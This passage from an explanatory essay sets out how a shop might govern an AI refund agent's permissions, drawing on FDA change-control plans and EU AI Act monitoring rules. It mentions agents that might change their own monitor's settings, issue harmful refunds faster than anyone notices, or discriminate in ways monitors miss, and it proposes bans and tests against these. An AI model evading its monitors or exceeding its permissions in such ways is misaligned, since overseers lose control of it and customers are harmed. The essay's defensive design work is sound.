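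This evidence doesn't show that the promise of later study caused any particular bad approval. The lower standard is deliberate and exists for seriously ill patients who can't wait. The leukaemia drug imatinib reached patients early by this route and transformed their treatment. Nobody knows how many of the disappointing drugs the FDA would have refused without the promise. The record better supports the narrower claim that the promised follow-up often comes late and that a product is hard to remove once people depend on it. OpenAI's failure to apply its monitors to the July tests is a similar case.

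A shop that wants to save staff time has much less reason to hurry than a cancer patient does. It could copy a December 2022 reform that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. The refund agent's monitor would have to run for a month at level 4 and catch most of a set of planted errors before anyone could grant the agent level 5. ICH similarly says that adaptive trials generally shouldn't replace proper dose-finding studies done beforehand.

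### Approving the rules for change

An organisation can combine fixed approval with live revision. It can approve the system's maximum permissions and the rules for changing them before deployment, then let the observer revise permissions within those limits. Clinical trials already use both, with an ethics board that approves the plan and a monitoring committee that follows the results.

US regulation of medical devices offers a closer model. A device that uses AI may need regular updates, and a new application for each would be slow. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in final form in August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 version, which *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a page by the consultancy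 Innolitics, now marks as obsolete.

The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The shop could write a plan with the same parts:

| Part of the FDA plan | What the shop might write |
|---|---|
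| Planned changes | The clerk may move the agent between levels 0 and 4. Level 5 becomes available if the agent meets the conditions below. |
| Methods for testing and making them | Accountants verify 300 refunds chosen at random, and no more than one is wrongful. The monitor has run throughout. The grant lapses after 60 days. |
| Assessment of their effects | The largest possible loss before anyone responds, the staff time saved and the kinds of fraud that a higher limit may attract. |

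Anything outside the plan needs a new approval. For example, an agent with a perfect record on refunds would still need a new approval before it could change customers' addresses. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

The combination keeps much of what is good about fixed approval. One person signs the plan, an auditor can compare each change with it, and nobody can talk the clerk into exceeding the ceiling. But these benefits depend on how precise the plan is. A clause such as "The agent may gain authority as its performance improves" would authorise almost anything, and the signature would make it look as if someone had considered the risks.

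The comparison with devices has limits. FDA plans cover changes to the device, while the shop's plan covers changes to what the agent may do. The manufacturer also carries out its own plan, but the shop should have someone outside the product team carry out its plan.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU AI Act has a rule much like the FDA's. It requires a formal assessment of "high-risk" AI systems before they go on the market, and a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, adds that the changes must appear in the system's technical documentation.

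The Act also requires monitoring after release. Under Article 72, the provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, it must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner in the most serious cases. In the Medicare case, that deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the break-in, but not its delay in noticing it.

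Article 26 comes closest to live revision. It requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to monitor it, and to suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The only response it specifies is suspension, which corresponds to level 0 rather than to an intermediate level. An organisation can still restrict the system earlier and less severely.

The dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 26, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

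| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act in general | 2 August 2026 |
| Main requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Main requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 72 and 73 are not postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear what these duties require of anyone yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template, is due by 2 September 2027. The European Union originally planned a binding template but dropped it to give providers more flexibility.

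High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's main requirements take effect are mostly exempt from them until their design changes significantly. This exemption gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid improving it. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. The longer deadlines also give providers more time to prepare, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes.

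The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, because paying refunds isn't among the listed uses. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be high-risk. The shop will therefore have to write its own rules for most of what its agents do.

### Which actions suit which design

The shop can decide action by action, by asking whether it can undo the harm, how quickly the harm grows and how soon anyone would notice:

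| Action | Can the shop undo it? | How fast does harm grow? | When would someone notice? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a refund | Yes | Slowly | When staff read the draft | Live revision |
| Pay up to $50 | Sometimes | Up to $2,000 a minute in a busy sale | Days to weeks | Live revision, with a fixed cap on unverified refunds |
| Pay up to $5,000 | Sometimes | A single payment can matter | Days to weeks | A person approves each payment until the agent meets conditions set in advance |
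| Publish a change to the website | Usually | Minutes | Minutes for a crash, months for a security hole | Live revision for text and layout, fixed approval for payment pages |
| Send bank details outside the shop | No | At once | Perhaps never | Fixed ban |
| Change its own monitor's settings | Not the harm it hides | At once | Perhaps never | Fixed ban |

Reversibility matters most. Speed and detection affect how much harm accumulates before the observer acts, but a single irreversible action may do too much harm on its own. A fixed ban is therefore the right default for irreversible actions the shop can do without. If the shop needs such an action, such as permanently deleting a customer's data on request, a person can approve each case.

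For reversible actions, the choice between live revision and fixed approval depends on how quickly the agent acts compared with how quickly evidence about its actions arrives. A single $50 refund is harmless, but an agent that issues 40 a minute can do a lot of damage before the first complaint arrives, so the refund row needs a cap. ICH notes the same difficulty in clinical trials, where an adaptive design may not be worth using if patients enrol quickly and their results arrive slowly.

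Detection is the easiest of the three to overestimate. Shajari warns that a written requirement protects no one if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it, and that this is true of many social and ethical requirements. Suppose the refund agent asks customers with foreign names for more proof than other customers. Each request is within its permissions, the customers don't know how the agent treats anyone else, and a monitor that checks for wrongful payments wouldn't flag the requests.

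A test before release could solve that problem by comparing the agent's answers to pairs of claims that are identical except for the name. A lower limit or a faster observer would not solve it. The clerk can repeat the test every month in case the agent has changed.
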